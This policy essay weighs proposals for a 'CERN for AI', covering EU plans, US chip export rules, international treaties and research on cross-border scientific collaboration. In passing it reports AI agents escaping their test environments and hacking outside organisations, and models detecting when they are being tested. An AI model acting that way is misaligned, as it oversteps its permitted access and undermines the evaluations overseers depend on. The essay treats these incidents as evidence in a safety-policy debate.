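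Juijn and colleagues would put the main research staff in one place and the computers on at most five campuses, which could be elsewhere. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, and spreading them across every member country would slow the work too much. They estimated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, to match the leading companies' computing power by 2026. In 2024 the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of them older models.

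The estimated cost was €31.5 billion over three years. Chips would take €13 billion, buildings and cooling €6.5 billion, and the connections between the chips €5 billion. A staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 a year each, would cost €4.5 billion, and energy and other running costs would take €2.5 billion. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years, so the laboratory would cost roughly three-quarters as much per year. The EU, member countries and companies would share the bill, and the laboratory would earn some income by licensing models and renting out spare computers.

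The founders would come from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The last three have strong AI research and could bring money. Second-tier members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive work. Political representatives of the member countries would set strategy and leave daily decisions to the management, with two boards of independent experts to advise them. The laboratory would publish its less dangerous models, license riskier ones to approved companies and run the most dangerous ones itself, so that customers never hold a copy.

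| Design | Members | May others build frontier AI? | Secrecy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that signs, ideally including the United States and China | No | Very strict, even towards most members | Member countries, under a treaty |
| Brundage's scenario | The United States and allies first, then China and eventually all countries | Yes, at least at first | Secure models in a fairly open organisation | Governments and companies, with a say for the public |
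| Centre for Future Generations' blueprint | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Yes | Most research open, sensitive work closed | Political representatives of member countries |

The blueprint's aims can conflict. The Centre for Future Generations wants the laboratory to be able one day to advance the world's most capable AI responsibly, and also to strengthen Europe's economy and security from its first day. Its researchers see these aims as compatible because hospitals and manufacturers hesitate to use AI they cannot rely on, so a more dependable European model would be both safer and easier to sell. But a safety method does the most good when everyone has it, and sharing it that widely would end any competitive advantage it gave Europe. A laboratory that counts on licence fees also has a reason to release a model early. To stop quick commercial wins from crowding out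 basic science, the think tank would reserve at least 25 per cent of spending on staff and computing for foundational work. The rest could include safety research too, but the blueprint sets no minimum for it.

A European laboratory would also add a competitor. The blueprint's designers think the world needs several centres of innovation, but Bostrom and Brundage think much of the danger comes from having several competitors. A very careful European laboratory might push its competitors to match its standards, but only if its products were good enough to take customers from them.

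### What the European Union has set up

The EU has used the name "CERN for AI" for programmes that are far smaller and looser. In early November 2025, nine months after Ursula von der Leyen compared the EU's computing programme to CERN, the Commission launched a "virtual institute" called RAISE. Its pilot has €107 million, and Horizon Europe is to contribute another €600 million for time on AI "gigafactories", the very large computing centres that Europe plans to build, according to InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025). Of the pilot's money, €75 million is for networks that train, attract and keep researchers. The pilot and the computing time together come to €707 million, about 2 per cent of what Juijn and colleagues thought a competitive laboratory would need.

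RAISE also has a different purpose. The Commission hopes the institute will help develop frontier AI, but its examples of what RAISE could achieve include better cancer treatments and better forecasts of earthquake damage. These scientific uses of AI would do little by themselves to make the most advanced models safe.

In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations had urged the Commission to make RAISE the research half of the think tank's proposed laboratory, with a central site, its own staff and independence from the Commission. The think tank also wanted RAISE to become the main user of the public share of Europe's new computing centres. The Commission instead chose to coordinate people and computers that remain in many places.

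In October 2026, at a summit in Dublin, the Commission invited companies and foundations to add their own money, computing time, models, data or training. The Brussels Times named seven that had made early pledges, including Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Google's pledge is modest. Up to 200 researchers will receive its scientific AI tools and share $3 million in computing credits, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*. That comes to $15,000 each if all 200 places are filled.

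The real CERN has also joined the initiative, though its project pools AI expertise across borders for physics research. It will work with Mistral on Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, which they hope will replace some of the specialised programs CERN uses to identify particles. The partners gave no budget or timetable, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

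Hoos and Irgens object to using CERN's name for anything without a treaty and a central site. They describe RAISE, the European Commission's AI-for-science programme, as largely a bundle of calls for grant applications. They also say it lacks the exchange of people at CERN, where scientists from all the member states work for a time and then take what they have learned home. RAISE differs further from CERN in accepting resources from Nvidia and Google, since CERN takes only public money to keep private interests out of its decisions.

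Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries to found a laboratory for the sake of independence. They compare Europe's reliance on American AI to its loss of scientists to the United States after the Second World War. Their argument is not based on the risk of AI accidents.

The think tank's blueprint would not be a CERN by their standard either. It would accept private funding and, for speed, use a joint undertaking, an existing form of public-private research body under EU law, instead of a new treaty. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was working ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a treaty organisation usually takes years to set up. But a body without a treaty may find it harder to secure money for decades ahead. The Commission hopes to expand RAISE in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, according to StartupCafe's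 *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială*, and governments could reopen the question in the budget after that.

### What each design depends on

A worldwide laboratory needs the leading countries to join. Without the United States, MAGIC's ban would bind mainly countries that are behind, and the most advanced work would continue outside it. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside, but they suggest that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development could each impose a national ban and later turn these bans into a treaty. So far the American and Chinese governments have discussed reporting incidents and exchanging test methods, which would require far less of them than giving up their own projects.

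Brundage's scenario depends less on everyone joining at once, since a few countries and companies could improve security and safety research without the rest. They would find it much harder to gain a lead large enough to let them pause. If China stayed outside the project and had its own supply of chips, it might erase that lead, and Brundage thinks it could become a closer competitor in computing power within several years. He hopes the project would still stay ahead by drawing on engineers and ideas from many countries.

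A European laboratory can begin without either power, but it would have to catch up with the leading companies. Juijn and colleagues aimed to match those companies' computing power by 2026. That year is nearly over, the laboratory does not exist, and companies have kept raising their spending. In its blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations took the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively few resources, as a sign that newcomers can compete through better methods. In its later submission on RAISE, though, the think tank stressed that DeepSeek had still needed billion-dollar investments comparable to those of Western companies.

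If the later reading is right, the laboratory's best hope is to find a new and safer kind of AI that companies have neglected. Even that might not put Europe in the lead. Once the laboratory published its design, companies with more computing power could build larger versions before it did, and if it kept the design secret, everyone else would go on using less safe AI.

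## The case against pooling: keep a national lead, or agree on rules first

Some opponents of pooling want their country to stay ahead in AI and fear it would lose its lead by sharing research. Others are happy for scientists to share, but think a new research body would distract governments from the laws and inspections that could restrain developers. This second group wants binding international commitments and the first wants fewer commitments, so the two have little in common beyond their opposition to pooling.

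### The case for staying ahead

A country with the most capable AI can prepare for dangers before anyone else can cause them. Its engineers can use a new model to find weaknesses in banks and power grids, and repair them months before a foreign model of the same strength exists. If its nearest rival is a year behind, the country can also hold back a risky model for several months and still be first.

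Pooling puts a country's lead at risk. Shared results may help a rival catch up, especially if they are dual-use, and foreign colleagues in a joint laboratory would see how the leader works. A country that agrees with a rival to slow down also has to trust that the rival is doing so. According to Fortune (2026), people have long believed that a pause would give China an advantage.

Defenders of a national lead also expect competition to produce faster progress than a joint plan would. Several companies can try different methods at once, customers leave the weaker products, and governments don't have to predict which method will work best.

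### The American government's position

President Trump argued for American leadership at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and will not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully. His reason was mainly economic. He credited AI with bringing prosperity to people around the world, and Interfax-Ukraine reported that he did not want to do anything that could destroy its potential. His vice-president, JD Vance, had warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that too much regulation could hold the industry back, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

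Trump was rejecting regulation, which leaves room to share some research. Nine days earlier, his treasury secretary had said he expected to exchange testing practices with China. At Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security, but China's account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

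The administration has been more concrete about protecting America's lead. Earlier export controls dealt mainly with shipments of advanced chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. The rule is meant to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

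Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of what Juijn and colleagues thought a competitive European laboratory would need. A foreign data centre that already has the chips also needs American permission if it later starts renting them out beyond the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

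These controls appeal strongly to this camp because they slow a rival without revealing anything to it, but they also restrict friendly countries. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The rule that followed a day later requires licences for many advanced chips going to Singapore and the Emirates. It also keeps Israeli chip designers from qualifying for one of the rule's two trusted categories, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A government that guards its lead has to treat its partners as possible sources of leaks, which makes them less likely to share their own findings with it.

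The administration has also restricted American companies, so it evidently accepts limits on frontier AI when it sets them itself. Fortune reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models.

### One project or several

Another argument for keeping AI development divided is that a merged project would increase the risk of a few people gaining too much power. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined proposals to combine Western development into one project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the overall balance very unclear, but tentatively guessed that a merger would do harm because of this risk. It recommended working to improve either arrangement over working to bring about a merger.

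Merging developers into a single project could concentrate power. While several developers have systems of similar strength, the others can resist one that misuses its system. Customers who dislike its terms can go elsewhere, and an engineer who objects to an order can resign and work for a competitor. A single project removes these checks. Its leaders might also need the consent of fewer people than earlier rulers did, because AI could do work that once required thousands of willing officials or soldiers.

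Against this, every additional developer is another possible source of a catastrophic accident. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing one, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

A merged project that took the same care would have only a 2 per cent chance of an accident. If a seizure of power were as bad as an accident, merging would reduce the total danger as long as it raised the chance of a seizure by less than about 7.6 percentage points.

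The result depends heavily on the assumption that the developers' accidents are independent. If all five use the same methods, they will tend to fail together, and the chance of an accident with five could also be close to 2 per cent. Merging them would then achieve little. But the case for several developers would weaken too, because five copies of one method offer little protection against a fault in it. Juijn and colleagues think companies mostly imitate one another.

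Forethought's analysis is about a Western project. In an international one, several governments with votes could block a leader who tried to take control, but if they failed, no outside developer of similar strength would remain to resist. A later Forethought working note tentatively favours an international project and includes a draft treaty for one, so the group's researchers do not all treat the concentration of power as a decisive objection. Brundage proposes to address that risk by dividing control of the computers among many parties.

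The objection is strongest against MAGIC, the proposed laboratory with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. It is weak against the AI Safety Project and the exchanges between government institutes, since neither would build frontier systems.

### Whether a lead helps if nobody can make AI safe

A lead gives a country time for safety work, but the time is useful only if people know what work to do. The country can make its next model safe to run without serious danger and stay ahead of its nearest rival only if its lead is longer than the work takes. If it has a twelve-month lead and the work takes nine months, it will still be three months ahead when it finishes. If the work would take three years, or if nobody knows how to do it, the lead mainly determines which country faces the danger first.

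The same comparison gives a leader a reason to pool some research. Suppose joint work with other countries shortens the safety work by four months but helps the rival catch up by one. The leader's margin, m − s, then grows by three months. If a finding instead shortens the safety work by one month and the lead by four, the margin shrinks by three months. Even a government that cares only about staying ahead should therefore share some safety research, and its disagreement with supporters of pooling should be about which findings to share.

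A national lead also differs from a company's lead. America may be a year ahead of China, but an American company cannot use that year if another American company is six weeks behind it. Only the government could make them all wait. Its interventions in the summer of 2026 suggest that it can hold back particular models for weeks, which gives some support to the case for relying on a lead. It is less clear that the government would hold back the whole industry for a year, given what Trump said in Shenzhen.

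The accidents of 2026 show that being ahead is not enough to ensure safety. In July OpenAI said its agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Two other American companies, Anthropic and Meta, also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Someone who favours keeping a national lead could reply that the companies were hurrying because rivals were close, and that a longer lead would have let them take more care. That may be true, but the lead would have to be much longer than any of them has.

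### Rules before research

The other camp argues that if AI could cause a catastrophe within months or a few years, governments should first stop the most dangerous work. A laboratory that takes years to set up would, in their view, come too late, so some of them regard a CERN for AI as a distraction. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away has less reason to agree, because a laboratory founded now could still produce results in time.

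They also believe the world lacks enforcement and political will more than research. Companies already know of precautions they don't take, and a new research centre could not force them to act. Bengio and colleagues lend this some support in the Singapore Consensus, where they accept that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. But ignorance is a serious problem too. In 2024 a group of leading AI experts estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety, and they also found institutions lacking (University of Oxford, 2024). This small share doesn't prove that more research would help, but it makes it hard to claim that enough has been done.

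From these two beliefs the critics judge each thing that people mean by a CERN for AI:

- A merger of all the leading companies, combined with a pause, would make the world safer. The critics do not expect it to happen, because the heads of rival companies would refuse to give up control, and creating a new public body is much easier than merging existing firms.
- A new public laboratory that builds its own models is politically more likely, especially in Europe. Without a pause elsewhere, the critics expect it to stay two or three generations of models behind, where it would do little for safety.
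- A centre for safety research alone could make useful discoveries, but no company would have to apply them.

The objection to the new laboratory is persuasive if the laboratory copies what companies do, but the Centre for Future Generations wants it to try approaches that companies neglect. The objection to a safety centre is weaker, because such a centre could develop the tests that regulators need, and a law could then require companies to pass them.

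This camp wants an international agreement on red lines rather than a laboratory, followed by a body to check that countries comply. A red line is something no developer may let an AI system do, such as help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Companies accepted a version of this idea at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where they promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, whereas governments would make the limits common and binding.

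The checking body would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards, inspects facilities and coordinates help in emergencies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for a similar body for AI. Hassabis wants both this body and a joint laboratory. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise combines an international agency with a partnership of companies and allied governments led by the United States.

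### What the nuclear and ozone treaties show

Supporters of agreeing on rules first say that earlier treaties also began with political agreement and added the technical machinery later. The two most famous examples fit this pattern less well than the European Union's AI Act, which legislators passed before anyone had settled every technical threshold.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. By the time the treaty obliged countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, the agency already had inspectors and some experience of using them. The first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of 1985, set no limits on any chemical. Its members promised to cooperate on research and monitoring, and agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The ozone case is closer to a precedent for pooling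 research first, although the research did not delay the rules for long.

The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stress how different the two technologies are. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal the room that holds it, but someone can copy a trained model onto another computer in minutes. Large data centres are easier to find, and most inspection plans focus on them. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, describes an agency that would know where the biggest ones are and could enter them. He thinks it would be useful but, judging by Iran's nuclear programme, could not prevent international crises over AI on its own.

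Inspectors also depend on governments to act on their reports. Lawfare draws a similar warning from the records of the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate in Iran, Syria and Russia. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, but its forces later used chemical weapons again.

### What governments have asked for

In September 2026 a group of governments took up much of the rules-first programme. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland lists 22 names from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according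 to Stanciuc, though Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain chaired the G20.

The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when AI crosses certain thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories also ask governments to give countries in every region access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which governments could hardly do without some pooling, though the call does not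 ask for a joint laboratory.

The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks it could waste time, because a world treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that he wants Europe and the United States to use existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. His advice follows from the camp's own belief that action is urgent, but it relies on an American government that opposes much of this regulation.

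Companies joined governments in signing the Paris Declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The declaration stayed open for signature, and the Dutch government's list has nine national leaders and nine companies. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit.

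The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce these promises. The French version of the published text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the matters that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

The declaration also promises a common framework for evaluation, supported by testing tools that keep pace with the models. Many of those tools do not exist yet, so this agreement on rules creates a need for research that a shared fund or laboratory could support.

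### Whether rules can come before tests

Governments can enforce some rules without new science. An inspector can check whether a company reported an incident, let evaluators in or shut down a system when ordered to. Computing power is also measurable, and Belfield proposes basing both national rules and international monitoring on it. America's new chip rule already sets a numerical threshold for computing power and requires data centres to know who their customers are. The rule controls who may use the chips, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting models are safe.

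Red lines about what a model can do are much harder to enforce. Suppose that 10 of 100 models can help someone make a biological weapon, and a test catches 8 of them but also flags 9 of the 90 harmless models. More than half of the 17 flagged models would be harmless, and two dangerous ones would pass. A company or government that wanted to ignore the result would have a good excuse. Current tests may be no better than this invented one. The automatic judges in the institutes' joint exercise often disagreed with human reviewers, and some models now detect that they are being tested.

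Governments could deal with this by starting with the rules they can already check and adding red lines as tests improve. They could also require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A regulator could then refuse permission without proving that the model is dangerous. But if nobody can supply convincing proof, such a rule amounts to a ban on new frontier models, and governments would have to be willing to keep it in force until research caught up.

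Better tests would not bring the United States and China into a treaty on red lines, which needs them at least as much as a joint laboratory does. Some supporters of a treaty to halt superintelligence acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and that inspections could leak secrets. Trump's government has refused that kind of bargain, though it still talks to China about exchanging ways to test models. For now, then, Washington is less likely to agree to rules first than to shared research on testing.

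## Does working across borders make research faster?

Supporters of pooling expect AI safety research to move faster when countries work together. If they are right, even a government that cares mainly about its lead in AI has a reason to take part. But if cross-border projects are slower, a joint laboratory would delay the findings it was set up to produce.

Research can speed up when teams know about each other's work and don't repeat it by accident. Cooperation also brings together skills and equipment that no single country has. A group in Canada might have a promising way to read a model's internal workings but no computers large enough to try it on a big model, while an institute in Japan has the computers but nobody who knows the method. People who can build on a finding also hear about it sooner if they already talk to the researchers who made it.

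Working together also takes time. Going from four groups to eight raises the number of pairs that need to keep in touch from 6 to 28. Governments that work together also have to agree on budgets and sites, as they did for the fusion project ITER, which is years behind schedule. Partners who merge also stop competing with each other, and many people think competition sped up the sequencing of the human genome.

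A merger can also reduce the number of methods tried. Suppose three teams each try a different method, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working within a year. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A merged team that put everyone on one method would have to more than double that method's chance of success to do as well. It could keep all three methods going, but its members would then have to keep funding methods that most of them doubt.

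### When scientists lost contact in 1914

The best evidence that contact between countries matters comes from the First World War, which suddenly cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept their former enemies out of most international conferences until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this break in contact to estimate how much scientists depend on foreign research.

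The First World War disrupted scientific contact between the opposing sides. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917, according to the dates librarians stamped on incoming copies. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent.

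Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before, so Iaria and colleagues concluded that most had not seen the new ones, rather than seen them and refused to cite them.

The break hurt some scientists more than others, which let Iaria and colleagues measure its effect. They looked at what researchers in each field and country had cited before the war, focusing on frontier research, which they defined as the most-cited 1 per cent of papers in a field, counting citations up to the present. American biochemists depended heavily on Germany, and about 32 per cent of their citations to frontier research went to the Central Powers, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. Both groups lived in the same country through the same war, so if biochemists' output fell further after 1914, the loss of German research is a likely reason.

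Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Among those in a position like the American biochemists', the number of papers published each year in leading journals fell by 33 per cent relative to those in a position like the biologists'. Italian physicists, who relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55 per cent fewer papers than they would have if they had relied only on frontier work from home. Losing the top 1 per cent of research had about twice the estimated effect of losing the top 3 per cent, so a few outstanding papers seem to have mattered most.

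The most original work declined too. In the exposed fields, a scientist's chance of publishing something that led to a Nobel nomination had been about one in a thousand each year, and the estimated drop was large enough to bring it to zero. Productive scientists lost far more papers than others, though they had also been publishing more.

War disrupts research in many ways, so Iaria and colleagues tested several other explanations. The result held when they left out chemists, many of whom had been drawn into weapons work, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. Obituaries showed that the scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. It is harder to explain why these scientists had still not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. Years cut off from leading research may do lasting damage, or something besides lost contact may have held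 their fields back.

The study supports sharing results more than it supports joint teams. Most of the scientists worked at their own universities before and after 1914, but they lost access to news of other people's discoveries. AI researchers can now read a foreign paper on the day it appears. They often cannot see unpublished work inside companies, though, so secrecy may now cut them off from the newest research more than borders do. Iaria and colleagues add that the hard part today is picking out the few important papers from millions, which personal contact makes easier. Staff exchanges between AI safety institutes could therefore help even where the institutes publish everything.

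### The tension between the United States and China

Relations between the United States and China worsened from 2016, a milder and more recent break that provides a second test. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to researchers in both countries up to 2019. In the United States, it compared researchers with Chinese names to similar colleagues without them. Those with Chinese names came to publish about 8 per cent fewer papers than their colleagues, and 11 per cent fewer in American journals. They also became about 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing altogether.

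Lost cooperation does not seem to be the main reason, because output fell by about as much among researchers who had no recorded ties to China, and the decline began before most of the government's formal restrictions. Flynn and colleagues think that many people felt unwelcome or feared suspicion. If so, a country can slow its own research by driving away people who already work there. Laboratories may also have had fewer good students to recruit, because students with Chinese names became 15 per cent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and many went to other English-speaking countries.

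The results for China bear more directly on the question of access. Scientists there began to cite American work less, especially the newest and most influential papers. Flynn and colleagues found that those who had relied on American research published 2.4 per cent fewer papers than those who had relied on British research, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

This break was far smaller than the one in 1914, so the result need not contradict the earlier evidence. The share of Chinese citations that went to American papers fell by 6.5 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for citations to enemy research after 1914. If the damage is proportional to the fall in citations, the 33 per cent loss after 1914 implies a loss of 33 × 6.5/85, or about 2.5 per cent, in the Chinese case. The two studies measure different things, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the Chinese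 result is about what one would expect if access to foreign research matters and most of that access survived.

American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive after the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, began to investigate links with China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues report this in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, which used the records of more than 113,000 scientists to compare them with Americans whose foreign partners were elsewhere. In an early version of the study, the number of papers hardly changed but citations fell by 7 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *China crackdown ‘hit US scientists’ research quality’*. Scientists told the researchers that they had become reluctant to work with Chinese partners and had lost access to talent, laboratories and equipment, according to *What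 Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Part of the fall in citations may have happened because Chinese scientists were citing American work less in general, and not because their former partners' research had got worse.

### Do joint papers do better?

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that Chinese and American AI research has more impact when the two countries' scientists work together than when each country works without the other (*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, 2023). Schmallenbach, Bärnighausen and Lerchenmueller found a similar pattern for international teams in nearly 400,000 papers that apply AI to biology and medicine (*The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research*).

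However, such results are hard to interpret because scientists choose their partners. Working across twelve time zones is inconvenient, so they may do it only for their best ideas. Well-known scientists have more foreign contacts, and their papers would attract attention with any co-author. A joint paper also has two home audiences, which can raise its citations even if the work is no better. Researchers can compare joint papers with others from the same field and year by equally senior authors, but they cannot measure how promising each idea was at the start. A paper's impact also doesn't show how long the work took.

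Another method is to remove joint papers from the count and see how much each country's total falls. *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, does this for the ten countries that published the most between 2010 and 2019. The other countries lose a larger share of their output than China does when the papers they wrote with China are removed. This measures how much the countries now work together, but it exaggerates what they would lose by stopping, because the scientists would spend the time on something else.

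### Projects spread over several universities

Studies of the projects themselves are less encouraging. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler first studied 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. According to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, while projects that combined more disciplines reported as many as the rest.

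Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, then studied 491 projects to find out why. They counted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when the researchers divided tasks clearly and passed on what they learned. Projects with more universities did less of both, which explained their poorer results. Distance therefore hurt projects largely by reducing coordination, which good management can partly correct. In the earlier study, bringing the researchers together in person helped only slightly.

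According to Cummings (2010), team members who work far apart have fewer informal conversations, share less background knowledge and lose track of what the others are doing. They misunderstand one another more often, wait longer for each other's work and give in to distractions at home. Cummings was also beginning to study differences between institutions, such as teaching schedules and rules for promotion. AI safety institutes differ in other ways. For example, one may want to publish a flaw in a model at once, while its partner has promised the developer to keep the flaw secret until it is fixed.

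All of these projects were American, so the partners mostly shared a language and a legal system. Governments would probably find working together harder. But the projects are old, and Mors notes that better information technology has made it easier for dispersed teams to coordinate. The researchers also judged their own success, and some of the problems may have needed several universities because they were unusually difficult.

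The First World War study and these two are compatible. Scientists gain a great deal from learning what others have found, but they lose time when a single project is spread across many places. Countries could get most of the gain and lose little time by circulating results quickly and leaving each project to one team, or to a few teams working on separate parts. The institutes' joint test of AI agents worked roughly this way. A joint laboratory would avoid the delays if its staff worked in one place, as at CERN. A "virtual institute" like the EU's RAISE is more likely to face them.

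### When joint planning leads to more research

Cooperation can also change how much research the partners choose to do. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, 1988) shows when two competing firms would do more research if they planned it together.

In their model, two identical firms make the same product, and each unit costs A to make before any research. Firm 1 can do research that lowers its own unit cost by x₁. A share β of this reduction spills over to firm 2 without payment, and firm 2's research helps firm 1 in the same way. Firm 2's unit cost is therefore

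A − x₂ − βx₁.

If β is 0, each firm keeps its methods completely secret, and if β is 1, each benefits from its rival's research as much as from its own. A reduction of x costs γx²/2 in research, where γ is a fixed number, so further reductions become increasingly expensive. The market price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. The firms first decide how much research to do and then how much to produce. Even when they plan their research together, they still compete for customers.

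Given both firms' research, firm 2 will produce

q₂ = [a − A + (2 − β)x₂ + (2β − 1)x₁] / 3b.

The last term in the brackets, (2β − 1)x₁, is the effect of firm 1's research on firm 2. The research lowers firm 2's costs by βx₁, which lets it sell more. It also lowers firm 1's costs by x₁, which lets firm 1 take some of firm 2's customers. A firm's own costs affect its sales twice as much as its rival's costs do, so the combined effect is 2βx₁ − x₁. Firm 1's research therefore helps firm 2 if β is more than one half and hurts it if β is less.

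A firm that plans alone ignores its effect on the other. If spillovers are large, it overlooks a benefit and does too little research for their joint profit. If they are small, it overlooks the harm and does too much. Planning together, the firms take both into account. Each firm's research is then

- alone: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- together: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

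The second is larger exactly when 1 + β is more than 2 − β, which means when β is more than one half. To see the size of the effect, take a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2:

| Share that spills over (β) | Cost reduction each firm seeks when planning alone | When planning together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| 1.0 | 14.3 | 40.0 |

A published safety method has a β close to 1, at least for developers with the skill and computing power to use it. In the model, countries would do considerably more of this research if they planned and paid for it together. A secret method for making models more capable has a low β, and joint planning would reduce such research. That is an argument against a joint laboratory for someone who wants the most capable AI soon, but Bostrom would see it as an argument in favour, since he hopes that partners who no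 longer race will advance more slowly.

The table also shows that sharing all results while still planning research separately can lead to smaller cost reductions than keeping most results secret. When β is 0.2, each of two firms aims to cut its costs by 26.3 through its own research, and the spillover from its rival brings the total to 31.6. If they agree to publish everything but still plan separately, β rises to 1 and each firm cuts its own effort to 14.3, because it can use whatever the other finds. Each firm's costs then fall by only 28.6. If they also plan together, each firm's costs fall by 80.

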